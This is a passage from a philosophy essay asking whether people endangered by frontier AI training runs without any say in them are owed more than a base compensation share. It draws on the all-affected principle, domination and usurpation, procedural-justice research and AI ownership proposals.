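Stilz agrees that self-determination is valuable but denies that votes secure it. In a world electorate of seven billion, one vote gives nobody meaningful control. A person at dinner with a large group of friends has more autonomy if they order their own meal than if the group votes on what they will eat. Majorities can also use fair procedures to dominate people. Stilz imagines that in 1945 the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after a joint referendum in which everyone had an equal vote and Americans far outnumbered Germans. The equal votes would not have made the annexation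 legitimate.

Stilz holds that people are self-determining when they share a commitment to a common political enterprise and its basic rules, even if they are often outvoted. This weakens the case for giving B a vote, but B's position still differs from A's. A can see the government that could regulate the run as a joint enterprise A belongs to, while B has no part in it.

Stilz also doubts that votes are always the best way to protect people. If factories in Peru polluted Bolivia, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians in a joint election and keep polluting. The Bolivians might do better with an international commission that had to hear their objections. This is a good reason to doubt that B should have a vote on American training runs, but not a reason to leave B out altogether. A say requires only a real opportunity to influence the decision, and B would have one if it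 could challenge a training run before a commission with the power to stop it.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen make the more basic objection that the principle is groundless, because it lacks a justification for giving people a right to take part in a decision just because it affects them. In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) makes the related complaint that arguments for global democracy don't adequately specify what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. Whether being affected gives someone a right to take part seems to depend on why democracy is valuable. If it is valuable because it produces good deliberation, for instance, a well-chosen sample of citizens might do better than everyone affected.

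Risk at least partly explains why people affected by a decision should have a say in it. An AI company collects much of the gain from a successful run, while most of the possible loss falls on other people. A company that decides alone therefore has an incentive to accept more danger than those people would. Giving them some influence helps correct this incentive.

This answer makes larger shares harder to justify. If the purpose of a say is to protect people, leaving B out is a problem because B may face too much risk, and the base share already pays for risk. An extra payment needs a reason other than protection, such as the domination and usurpation of judgement that Gray thinks a say should guard against.

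### Outsiders and AI companies

Some critics accept the all-affected principle in politics but not inside AI companies. One recent argument is that a company cannot in practice include everyone its decisions affect, and that employees have a stronger claim than outsiders because they share a culture and identity and have to follow the company's orders. On this view, outsiders may deserve a hearing, but not a role equal to employees' in research or internal oversight.

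Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, reaches a different conclusion about corporations in general. Stehr argues that the all-affected principle suits corporations best, even though it brings in a very wide range of people, and that principles based on coercion or subjection fail to capture what is distinctive about a corporation. Gould, in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, also sees a democratic deficit in corporate firms, since people whose lives are deeply affected by a firm often have no right to take part in its decisions.

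The argument for excluding outsiders is convincing for most of what AI companies do, such as designing products. It is much less convincing for a dangerous training run, because a shared culture among employees doesn't justify letting them decide how much danger strangers should face. The argument also opposes equal participation within the company but allows a democratic state to control the company from outside, which is compatible with Step 2. But if only one state has control, its own voters gain a say and B does not.

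### The version that supports step 2

The exposure version gives the best support for step 2, once it is amended to cover companies as well as governments and to exempt decisions that fall within the decider's own rights. On the amended version, A, B and C were all entitled to some real influence over a seriously risky training run, though not necessarily to a vote. The same goes for D, if a representative can exercise that influence on a child's behalf.

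Step 2 works only if the principle establishes an entitlement. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision affects people who have no influence over it, this is a sign that something may be wrong, though another theory might explain the problem better. A critic could accept the tripwire and still say that the problem in B's case was a lack of protection from danger. The protective argument also gives B a reasonable claim to influence, because companies have an incentive to take too much risk with other people's lives. But that claim is less secure than C's claim to a vote in C's own country. Someone who accepts only the all-subjected principle would have to drop B from the argument, and could keep C only where C's government decides whether the training run goes ahead.

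## Why a missing say might create a debt

Even if B was entitled to some influence over a risky training run and had none, it doesn't follow that anyone owes B money. If a club forgets to tell a member about its annual meeting, it can correct the mistake by holding the vote again, without paying her. The all-affected principle concerns who should take part in a decision, not what people can claim when others decide without them.

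At least three arguments could supply such a rule. Payment might stand in for a vote that nobody can arrange, or it might repair a past wrong. Or the people who gained by leaving B out might have to give up that gain. The arguments differ on who owes the debt and how much, and not all of them give B more than A.

### Payment in place of a vote

A worldwide vote on nearly everything is out of reach, so Goodin ends *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) with a second-best proposal. Under a globally agreed body of international law, people could claim compensation when decisions made elsewhere affected their interests. Earlier in the article, he gives the example of a national fishing quota, which binds only that country's boats but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Under a compensation scheme, foreign crews would still have no vote on the quota, but they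 could claim for the fish they lost.

The same idea applies to a training run. No global electorate exists to vote on the run, so B would have a claim against the company or its government instead. If the purpose of a vote is to protect B's interests, a payment that replaces it should match the expected harm to those interests. The run's expected harm to B is 10 units, so B would be owed 10. But B's base share of 10 already covers that risk, so another 10 would compensate B twice for the same harm.

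So if everyone exposed receives a base share, this argument adds nothing to B's share. It gives B more than A only if exposure alone earns no payment. In that case, A gets nothing because A could vote, and B gets 10 because B could not. That seems hard on A, whose vote did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

It is also unclear whether money is the next best thing to a vote. Lagerspetz points out that choosing the best approximation to an ideal requires a measure of closeness. If the ideal has several parts, one arrangement may come closer in one respect and a second in another, with neither closer overall. Money protects B's interests better than a seat on an advisory panel does, but the seat gives B more voice. A world assembly chosen by lot treats people more equally than the panel does, but leaves most of them with neither money nor voice. The obvious reason to rank money first is that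 protecting people's interests matters most, which again ties the payment to the size of the danger.

### Repair for a past wrong

Repair could justify more than the base share because it compensates for something else. If the company wronged B by deciding without B, the 10 units for the danger do not compensate for that wrong. A, who had elected representatives, has a weaker complaint of this kind or none. Whether being denied a say is a wrong apart from the risk is disputed. Even if it is, repair is owed only if someone is responsible for the wrong.

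The company could not have given B a vote, since no institution exists through which people in every country could cast one. But it could have given B a lesser say by publishing its risk estimate and waiting for objections, or by agreeing to let an international panel delay the run. It is responsible for not doing these things, though not for the lack of a way to hold a worldwide vote.

This is a problem for the case for larger shares. If giving B a say was impossible, it is hard to find a wrongdoer, and B is left with payment in place of a vote, which amounts to the base share. If it was possible, there is a wrongdoer, but the natural demand is that the wrongdoer start giving B a say. Money then matters mainly for decisions already made.

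Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, examines two arguments for the all-affected principle and finds that they establish only a duty to justify a decision to the people it affects, not a right to be included in making it. On this view, the company owed B reasons. If it gave none, repair would begin with an explanation, and it is difficult to say how much money B would be owed for the lack of one.

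Owen does leave room for a stronger claim at an earlier stage. In Owen's view, everyone affected should be included in deciding whether to set up a common political body, and those subject to that body should then govern it. So B might have a right to help decide whether to create a world authority for AI, even without a right to vote on each run. But a missing say in that decision is even harder to price than a missing say over one run.

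### Gains from other people's exclusion

Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic duties. Why we should vote to rectify political injustice* that all voters benefit when their country unjustly denies others the vote, and that this gives them special duties to correct the injustice. One possible benefit is greater influence for each voter, since extending the vote reduces the weight of existing votes, as Goodin notes in a chapter of Fung and Gray's collection *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024).

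Beckman's duties concern how to vote. Voters can use their votes to restore what the excluded people lacked, to compensate them, or to give up the benefits of their exclusion. A voter can therefore meet the duty by supporting inclusion, without paying anyone. To argue from this duty to a larger share of AI's gains, one would also have to show that leaving B out of decisions about AI is unjust in the way Beckman thinks some exclusions from the suffrage are, and that the duty extends from voters to AI companies and their investors. These companies and investors gain the most from B's exclusion if it let them avoid delays or safety spending that people in B's position would have insisted on.

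A debt based on the gain can differ greatly from what B lost. Suppose a company saved $5 billion by skipping safety work that people abroad would have demanded. Divided among roughly eight billion people, that is about 60 cents each. If the company saved $500 billion, each person would get about $60, although the danger they faced and their exclusion might be the same in both cases. Someone would also have to estimate what billions of people would have demanded. And a duty to give up a gain does not settle who should receive it. The company could fulfill that duty by giving the money to a safety institute, which would leave B with nothing.

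The argument also implies that A, as a voter in a developer country, might have duties towards B, even though A carries the same 1% risk and has very little influence over AI companies. It seems fair to ask A to support a candidate who would include B, if there is one, but much less fair to reduce A's share. C's country has no competitive elections, so the officials who rule without C's vote are the ones who benefit from C's exclusion.

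### Compensation when nobody did wrong

Contractualists judge an activity by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. Some of them think people can be owed compensation even when no one has done wrong. Endörfer discusses an imaginary Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. In the example, ten million people live under the flight paths but don't fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury.

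The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit the flights if airlines took due care and anyone injured had a claim to compensation. Endörfer explains why by drawing on another contractualist, Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a principle if a similar benefit is available at lower risk to them. Compensation reduces how much Jeb stands to lose, so he can reject flights without it whenever flights with it are feasible. "Compensation" is meant broadly here, and Jeb can claim it even if permitting the flights did not wrong him.

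The same reasoning supports paying people whom a training run endangers, provided the payment is affordable. But A can reject uncompensated danger on the same grounds as B, so the reasoning supports paying them equally. It is a good argument for the base share, but not for giving B more.

Endörfer's case for paying victims after the harm fits aviation better than an AI catastrophe. When ten million people are under the flight paths and accidents happen separately, someone will almost certainly get hurt, and Endörfer thinks that person's whole loss should count even before anyone knows who it will be. A global AI catastrophe would harm nearly everyone or no one. At a 1% risk, there will probably be no victims, however many people are exposed. Endörfer concedes that when it isn't almost certain that someone will be hurt, it may be legitimate to discount losses by their improbability. That makes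 payment for risk easier to defend for AI than in Jeb's case.

Ferretti gives a qualified defence of payment before harm occurs. Polluters would pay a levy in advance to benefit people whose health they put at risk. Ferretti argues that risk may worsen people's prospects even if their welfare is unchanged, because they are more likely to fall ill or see their property lose value. The levy is meant to improve those prospects, and with them people's overall freedom, rather than restore an earlier level of welfare.

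If exposure to a danger is a loss of freedom, having no influence over that danger might make the loss larger. Ferretti does not propose this, and the lack of influence would probably add little to the loss. A's freedom to influence a training run is tiny, so B's lack of it can't make B much less free than A. Money would also increase B's freedom in other parts of life without giving B any more power over the next run.

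Contractualists also recognise complaints that no payment can resolve. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once and fully compensates the stranger for any injury. This is plainly wrong despite the compensation. People can reject conduct that is unfair or threatens their autonomy, even if they are compensated for it. Without this limit, compensation would become what Peter Railton, quoted by Endörfer, calls "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

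If deciding without B is that kind of conduct, the company cannot buy permission for it in advance. But if it goes ahead anyway, it has wronged B and may owe B compensation, which the objection does not rule out.

### Is money a fitting remedy?

The most obvious objection to step 5 is that people who lack a say should get one. Goodin's 2024 chapter in Fung and Gray supports this. He argues that restricting the vote to people who live near one another once made sense, because neighbours affected one another most often, deeply and certainly. Globalisation has weakened that connection between living nearby and being affected. He concludes that distant people whom a country's laws systematically affect should have votes, perhaps only on those laws, much as federal systems divide authority by subject. An international body with power over dangerous training runs and nothing else would fit this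 model without being a world government.

The objection is convincing for future decisions, because even a fair payment depends on someone having a say. B's payment of 10 units is based on a 1% risk. If the company puts the risk at 0.1%, B gets 1 unit, and without a say, B cannot challenge that estimate.

Payment might also make it easier to keep excluding people. Goodin recalls that before the Great Reform Act of 1832, the radical British newspaper the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected people who had won their own freedom to help others win theirs. Once middle-class people had the vote, they lost interest in extending it. Voters and companies that control AI have a similar reason to pay outsiders rather than share power with them, especially if the payment is small.

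On the other hand, a charge for leaving people out gives companies a reason to include them. At $10 per person, excluding eight billion people would cost $80 billion, and a company could fund a great deal of consultation for less than that. But it might look for the cheapest exercise that counted as a say, such as an online survey it was free to ignore. To avoid this, the charge would have to continue until people had real influence, and B would have to keep the claim to be included even after taking the money.

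Another objection is that nobody compensates citizens for being outvoted. Suppose A votes for a candidate who promises to stop the run, and the candidate loses. A faces the same danger as B and gets nothing for being outvoted, so why should B get something for having had no vote? When a government takes land for a road, it typically pays the owners for the land. An owner who voted against the road gets no more than one who voted for it, and a foreign owner gets nothing extra for having had no vote.

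A defender of larger shares can reply that A had a chance to prevail under rules that counted A's vote equally, while B had no chance. This reply works only if being counted has some value apart from getting one's way. If a say matters only because it can protect people, A and B should receive the same, since neither was protected.

### The Swiss nuclear-waste survey

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied how people react when money enters a decision about risk. They asked Swiss residents of places that might have to host a nuclear-waste repository whether they would accept it, then asked them again with compensation on offer.

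| Survey | Support without payment | Support with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 residents | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 residents | 41.0% | 27.4% |

In the larger survey, support fell from about 155 people to about 75. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) takes these figures from the economists' 1997 paper *The Cost of Price Incentives* and adds that the size of the offer made no difference.

Ordinary price theory predicts that more people will accept a burden if someone pays them. The usual explanation for the opposite result is that some residents were willing to host the waste out of civic duty, and the offer of payment undermined that motive, an effect called crowding out. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) reviews laboratory and other evidence and finds compelling support for the effect, but also finds conditions in which payment strengthens motivation. Having a say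 may work differently from money, since *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) reports that the chance to take part in Swiss referendums tends to raise civic virtue.

The survey suggests that an AI company's attempt to buy public acceptance could backfire, because people may become less willing to carry the risk if they think a payment is meant to get them to agree. This problem mainly affects payments offered in exchange for permission.

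The survey is much weaker evidence about whether B has a claim to money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents for their agreement, and residents could refuse, whereas nobody asks B. The survey also measured willingness to host the repository, not beliefs about what is fair afterwards. A resident could reject the offer and still think that a village forced to take the waste should receive compensation. And because the survey compared payment with no payment, it can't show whether people think those without a say should get more. Testing that would require varying who had a say while keeping the risk the same.

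### Money with control attached

Ownership could give people both money and influence. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from an organisation that promotes new designs for markets and democracy, argues that a stake is more durable than a cash transfer, which lasts only while it is politically convenient. But the current proposals differ in who would own what, and few would do much for B.

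| Proposal | Who receives the money? | Who gains control? |
|---|---|---|
| Data equity | People whose work trained the model | Contributors, if their shares carry votes |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Americans | Whoever directs the fund's shares |
| Partial common ownership | A public fund | The government, within public rules |

Data equity goes back to a memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and recently became public in a lawsuit. Contributors would hold equity in a model in proportion to what they put in. They would be paid for their work, regardless of their exposure. A novelist in California would get a stake, however much say the novelist already has, while a girl in Azerbaijan who has published nothing would get none.

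Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a one-time tax on large AI developers, payable in stock, to move half of their equity into a fund that paid every American a dividend. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* calls the tax a reasonable compensatory measure, but argues that people deserve control over AI as well as a share of the profits. Half the ordinary shares in a company usually carry a great deal of voting power, so the fund might significantly influence training runs. But because the fund would be American, A would gain money and perhaps some control while B gained neither, which would widen the gap between them.

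Under partial common ownership, the most unusual of the three, a developer names a price for its model, pays a regular fee based on that price, and has to sell at that price if the government wants to buy. If the fee is 5% a year, a developer that values its model at $100 billion pays $5 billion. It could cut the fee to $2 billion by naming $40 billion, but then the government could buy the model for that price. RadicalxChange also describes a version in which a public trust owns the model permanently and licenses it to operators that have passed a safety review. That would give the public some power over how companies use and develop a model. But the public would have no say in the decision to train the model unless the licence covered new runs, and B would have no say at all unless the trust were international.

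A scheme for people without a say could put shares that carry votes on dangerous training runs in an international fund on their behalf. Giving the shares to individuals would be risky. When Russia gave citizens shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-placed buyers quickly bought them cheaply. A poor person in B's country would have a strong reason to sell, and the vote would go with the share. A collective fund avoids this, but RadicalxChange warns that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow and are vulnerable to capture.

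Shareholders' votes also normally depend on how much they own, which is a poor way to represent people who all face the same risk. And owners profit when the company does. Participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. The fund's representatives would be similarly tempted not to object to a risky but lucrative training run.

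Separating the two rights could reduce the temptation. Some governments hold a "golden share" in a company, which lets them veto certain decisions but gives them little or no claim on profits. People without a say could hold a golden share in each frontier developer, with a veto over training runs above an agreed level of risk, and receive their compensation from somewhere else. They would then have no financial reason to allow a dangerous run. This would remedy their exclusion from future decisions better than a larger dividend would.

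### When it is too late to give someone a say

Suppose the club that forgot to invite a member to its meeting voted there to sell the clubhouse, and the buyer has since demolished it. Holding the vote again would now be pointless. If she still has a claim, it must be for something other than a vote.

Past training runs are like this, since nobody can vote in December on a run that finished in June. A say over later runs does nothing about the danger people have already faced. By the time D can vote, the decisions of 2026 will be long past. Even if governments agreed tomorrow to give B representation, companies would train more models before it was set up. Step 5 is most plausible in these cases, because the better remedy is no longer available.

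The debt would then work somewhat like back pay. Suppose the 1% risk comes from ten training runs, each with a 0.1% chance of costing a person 1,000 units. The base share is 1 unit per run, or 10 in total. B gets a real say after the sixth run. If *x* is the right addition for one run decided without B, the shares are:

- A: 10
- B: 10 + 6*x*

B's addition stops growing once B has a say, but B keeps what has built up. If being denied a say is neither a wrong nor a harm in itself, *x* is zero and the two shares are equal.

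Some past runs might not count. If nobody could have given B a say over the first two runs, for instance because no one had yet recognised the danger, there was no wrong to repair, and B gets only the base share for them. The addition would then be 4*x*. But a company that could have consulted B and instead waited until the run was over owes the addition for that run, and must also consult B before the next one.

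## Whether being denied a say is a wrong apart from the risk

B should receive extra for runs decided without B only if being left out was a wrong or a harm apart from the danger. We can't tell from B's own case, because B both lacked a say and faced the danger, but we can separate the two by comparing four other people. Suppose a company plans a training run that would give everyone it endangers a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and that no disaster happens.

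| Person | What happened | Had a say? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | The company asked her. She could have refused, and she agreed. | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | Everyone at risk had an equal vote. He voted against the run and lost. | Yes | Yes |
| Grace | The company went ahead without asking her. | No | Yes |
| Hugo | The company planned the run without asking him, then cancelled it. | No | No |

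Esther has the weakest complaint. If she understood the danger and nobody pressured her, the company did not wrong her by going ahead. She may still be due a base share of 10, since exposure alone is enough for that.

Farid did not agree to the risk just by losing a vote on it. He can still say that the majority had no business putting him in danger, especially if it also keeps most of the gains, but he can't say that it left him out of the decision.

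Grace has the same objection to the danger as Farid. If she has a further complaint, it is that the company decided without her. Farid is a better comparison than Esther for measuring this, because neither he nor Grace accepted the risk and they differ only in whether they had a vote. Esther accepted the risk, which may have cancelled any complaint she had about the danger.

Hugo was never in danger from the run. If he has a complaint, a missing say can wrong someone without any exposure at all.

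### Power that nobody uses

Gray's work on democratic inclusion suggests that Hugo does have a complaint. In Gray's example, the United States plans a law that would send heavy pollution into Canada. Canadians seem entitled to some part in that decision, since their health is at stake. The United States then drops the plan, so no Canadian breathes the pollution, but it can still pass the law whenever it likes. Gray thinks this is objectionable whether or not the pollution ever comes, because the United States has a one-sided power over Canadians' basic interests that Canada cannot check.

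This is a complaint about domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere in one's life without adequate checks. It also explains why the men who propose to a woman in Nozick's example have no right to a vote on whom she marries. Her refusal affects them deeply, but she does not dominate them, because they can still run their own lives.

A critic could answer that the Canadians are still at risk, because a law that Congress drops this year may come back next year. If the chance of that is one in ten, and each Canadian would lose 100 units under the law, their expected loss is 10 units, and that risk explains why they object. To show that power matters in itself, an example has to remove the risk and leave the power in place.

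Republican philosophers, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, have such an example. An enslaved man has a kind master who lets him do whatever he wants and will almost certainly never interfere. But the man depends entirely on the master's goodwill, and it is hard to deny that he is unfree. It is less clear how much this shows about Hugo, because a master has legal power over every part of the man's life, while an AI company has power over one danger. The company that cancelled its run could also schedule another next month, so Hugo, like the Canadians, may be objecting mainly to a future risk.

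Gray describes a separate complaint, usurpation, in which some people make a decision that belongs wholly or equally to others. A technocrat might follow every rule, know exactly what is good for her constituents and never act arbitrarily, yet not ask them to defer to her. They probably would if she asked. Gray thinks she wrongs them, even though she does not dominate them and they do well under her rule.

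The charge of usurpation fits C's case better than B's. In most of Gray's cases, an organisation makes decisions on people's behalf and leaves them with the resulting obligations, as when the International Monetary Fund steps in to manage a country's fiscal policy. C's government likewise claims to act for C. An AI company does not claim to act for B, and B does not have to help carry out the training run. Gray does include companies that ignore communities with a stake in what they do, but to rely on this, B would first have to show that the decision was partly B's to make. The exposure version of the all-affected principle might show that, but if it fails, so does B's charge of usurpation. B can still complain of domination without claiming any right to vote on the run.

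The two complaints also build up differently with repeated runs. If deciding a run without B usurps B's judgement, a company that decides ten runs without B usurps it ten times. Domination lasts as long as the unchecked power does, so ten runs in a year would not obviously be ten times as bad as one. Adding the same amount for every run therefore makes more sense as a response to usurpation than to domination.

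### Risk as a form of domination

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. Some threw rocks at the cars or waved guns. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use her complaint to argue that some ways of imposing risk are wrong because they dominate people.

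They look for three features:

- **A difference in power.** The residents could not put the company in comparable danger. This feature is typical but not essential, since two drunk drivers who endanger each other also dominate each other.
- **Dependence.** The residents' safety depended on the company's choices, and they could not easily get away from the cars.
- **Arbitrariness.** The company could impose the risk at will and with impunity. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

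A frontier training run has all three to some degree. B has no comparable power over the company. A family in Chandler could have moved to another town, though not easily, but nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. The company can also start the run when it chooses, although a developer in the United States now faces a government that controls some releases and might control more. That government is a check on the company, and A can vote in its elections, so the company dominates A slightly less than it dominates B.

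Maheshwari and Nyholm say that domination comes in degrees, so even a small difference of this kind can matter. They also say that people may remain dominated after receiving money, which is a reason to prefer remedies that give them power.

One objection is that the risk may only be a symptom of some other wrong. In March 2020, janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors hadn't told them that people with the coronavirus had used the rooms they were sent to clean. Employers already have a good deal of power over cleaners, so perhaps the wrong lay in the employment relationship. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing a risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to a new part of someone's life. For example, an employer who already controlled a janitor's hours may now also control her health.

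This objection is much weaker in the case of AI. The girl in Azerbaijan had no relationship with any AI company before its systems could endanger her, so the risk created her dependence. But that makes it harder to call the domination a wrong apart from the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm use domination to explain why certain risks are wrong to impose, rather than presenting it as an additional wrong.

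Another objection is that the account covers too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and every driver does the same to other road users. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that such cases may involve some domination, but they think the benefits of driving and frisbee usually outweigh it. They do not think future benefits outweighed the residents' complaint in Chandler.

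That reply is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier remark that a dominating relationship is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. It also gives AI developers an obvious defence, since the benefits of AI could be far greater than those of driverless taxis. Even if that defence succeeds, the developers might still owe something. A driver who swerves through a garden fence to avoid hitting a child does the right thing but should still pay for the fence. The complaint would have to be serious enough to call for payment, because otherwise everyone who throws a frisbee would owe money to the people sitting nearby.

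The last objection is that the account covers too little. Maheshwari and Nyholm rely on Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which he meant as an account of how adults should treat one another. It does not readily explain what is wrong with endangering a baby or a dog. They discuss the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who edited the genes of two embryos that became twin girls, and allow that putting the girls at risk may have been wrong for a reason other than domination, such as a failure of care. If so, a company that endangers D, the nine-year-old, may wrong D without dominating D in Pettit's sense.

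### Standing as an equal

Being left out might also wrong people by marking them as inferior. Many philosophers give this as a reason for equal voting rights, and the wrong does not depend on whether the excluded people would have voted or what would have happened if they had.

Brennan (2012), in *Political Liberty*, thinks the connection between votes and status is an accident of culture. If a red scarf from the government were the sign of full membership in a country, and the government gave one to everybody except gay people, they would be right to protest, because going without a scarf would be humiliating. But the sensible conclusion would be that people should stop attaching status to scarves. Brennan thinks the same about the vote, and would like people to regard it as something like a hairdresser's licence.

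González-Ricoy and Queralt (2018), in *Political Liberties and Social Equality*, reply that a vote, unlike a scarf, gives its holder power. Political power reaches into almost every part of life, is hard to escape, is backed by the threat of force and overrides private decisions. In a country where only men can vote, women are at the mercy of men, however anyone feels about it. The exclusion also lowers women's position relative to men's, and it amounts to a public failure to recognise that women can use power responsibly.

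They add that this is true even of an anarchist who never intends to vote, because the anarchist might change their mind. Spanish anarchists traditionally despised elections, but in 1936 they voted in large numbers for the Popular Front and helped remove the conservative government.

The reply to Brennan is convincing, at least for political power as it now exists. It supports a separate complaint for C, whose government makes coercive laws and denies C a real vote. It is harder to extend to B. An AI company's power over a training run could affect B's whole life, and B cannot escape it, but the company does not give B orders or send officials to enforce them. B's exclusion also need not imply that B is incapable of political judgement, since nobody thinks this of Canadians because they can't vote in American elections. B has the same vote as other citizens of B's country, and so keeps equal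 standing there.

Excluded countries may still lose some standing relative to others. If people in two or three countries can influence a danger to everyone and people elsewhere cannot, the excluded countries start to look lower in status. González-Ricoy and Queralt hold that the status attached to political rights depends partly on how much power those rights carry. By the same reasoning, B's exclusion would matter more if A's government gained real authority over training runs. The slight to B is small at present because A's advantage is small.

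### If a say matters only for its results

On the instrumental view, a say is valuable only because it leads to better decisions or protects people's interests. Hugo then has no complaint about the cancelled run, because things turned out as well for him as they could have. Grace is also no worse off than Farid, because his vote did not protect him and they ended up in the same danger.

Even if Grace's exclusion made the danger worse, as a defender of larger shares might answer, that may be no reason to give B a larger share than A. Suppose that consulting people like Grace would have led the company to spend longer on safety and cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%. Excluding them then raised each person's expected loss by 0.4% of 1,000, or 4 units. But the base share already includes those 4 units, because it compensates for the full 1% risk. The added loss is also the same for everyone, because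 nobody can make a global catastrophe less likely for B without making it less likely for A. If the company ignores people in B's country and takes more risk as a result, A's expected loss rises by 4 units too.

Brennan is sceptical about how much a say is worth to the person who has it. He argues that most people would not lose much if they individually lost the rights to vote and to stand for office. A career politician needs those rights to live the life they want, but a woman who dreams of owning a pet-grooming business may have little use for them. The rights could still be valuable in the aggregate, if democracy governs better than the alternatives.

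Brennan distinguishes how bad it is to lose a right from how unjust it is to take it away, and takes a position only on how bad it is. A thief who steals junk from someone's basement treats the owner disrespectfully, even if the owner is glad to be rid of it. Similarly, the company could wrong B by making a decision without B that B was entitled to share in, even if B's part in it would have been worth almost nothing. Brennan also concedes that if justice requires democracy, political rights are valuable at least as a part of a just society.

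Brennan's scepticism therefore counts more against the claim that B lost something than against the claim that the company wronged B. How much extra B is owed depends on which claim justifies the payment. Payment for a loss can be matched to the size of the loss, which on Brennan's view would usually be tiny. There is no such measure for a wrong that caused the victim no loss. The thief owes the owner of the junk an apology, but it is not obvious that the thief owes more than a token sum.

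### Speaking after the decision

Psychologists have tested whether people value being heard only because it might change the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task and a target to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the target, still judged it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling more in control explained only part of the effect.

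The opportunity to speak also seems to be what matters. *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This fits the definition of a say as an opportunity.

So people don't judge fairness purely by results. This counts against the instrumental view as a description of how people think, and somewhat supports the idea that being heard is a sign of respect. But it doesn't establish what a company owes to people it ignored. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, say that their work in this field concerns people's perceptions of justice rather than an objective definition of it.

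Perceptions are a poor guide here because they are too easy to change. If feeling fairly treated settled what people were owed, a company could reduce what it owed B by opening a comments page the day after the run finished, when it was too late for B to have a say in the decision. The girl in Azerbaijan, who has never heard of AI, has no sense of unfairness to measure, but her ignorance can hardly reduce what the company owes her. The students also had very little at stake. People facing a real danger may care much more about its size than about who consulted them, or a pointless hearing may make them angry.

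Brockner and Wiesenfeld report earlier findings that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their opinion of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure is fair. If that applies to AI, a larger payment might leave B satisfied with the amount but just as critical of the company.

### Does the base share already pay for it?

Several philosophers think that imposing a risk on people is wrong partly because those people lack control over it. If that is right, it may be a mistake to compensate them separately for the danger and for being denied a say.

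Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss three such philosophers. Aaron James holds that people have a basic interest in avoiding certain risks, especially those outside their control. One way to respect that interest is to let them control how much risk they face. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves the person with fewer safe options. On his account, whoever imposes the risk also claims the person's own authority over their life.

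Rahul Kumar gives the example of a drunk driver who speeds past another motorist without hitting anyone. Kumar says the driver has "taken your life in his hands", and wrongs the motorist by violating the reasonable expectation that drivers will keep the danger within acceptable limits. Being denied a say matters less on this account, because a company could keep a risk within acceptable limits without asking anyone. In *Risking Future Generations* (2018), Kumar applies the same kind of theory to people who do not yet exist, and argues that a policy that endangers them can wrong them. Nobody could have asked them first, so their complaint must be about how the policy treats their interests.

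These accounts, particularly those of James and Oberdiek, suggest an objection to larger shares:

1. The base share compensates people for the wrong of exposing them to risk.
2. Part of that wrong is that someone else took control of a danger to their lives.
3. So the base share already compensates them for lacking control.
4. Lacking a say is the same thing as lacking control over the danger.
5. So an addition for lacking a say compensates them twice for the same wrong.

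If premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, the conclusion follows. But each of them is open to doubt.

After co-writing the paper on domination, Maheshwari defended an account of wrongful risking that leaves control out. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, considers Bill, who for fun puts a gun to the head of Joe, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun had a one in six chance of firing, but it did not fire. Most people would say this was wrong because Bill could have killed Joe. Maheshwari agrees and thinks that risking a harm is wrong because causing that harm is wrong. One piece of evidence is that risking a harm seems more wrong the more wrong it is to cause that harm. For example, risking someone's death is worse than risking a bruise at the same odds.

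On this account premise 2 is false, because the wrong of exposing Joe to danger comes from the wrong of killing him. An objection to the company's failure to consult Grace would need a separate argument. The account does not supply one but allows for it, since payment for the danger would not cover the failure to consult her.

Premise 1 is the weakest point, because the base share depends only on the size of the loss and its probability. Esther and Grace each have a share of 10, although Esther agreed to the run and could have stopped the company from exposing her. If Esther had refused to take part and then faced the same danger anyway, her share would still be 10. The base share cannot be compensating people for a lack of control, since it is the same whether or not they have control.

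The objection does rule out one way of setting the shares. Someone might raise Grace's base share from 10 to 15 because they think an imposed risk is worse than a chosen one. Adding another 5 because she had no say would then probably pay her twice for the same thing. The extra 5 could go into the base share or the addition, but not both.

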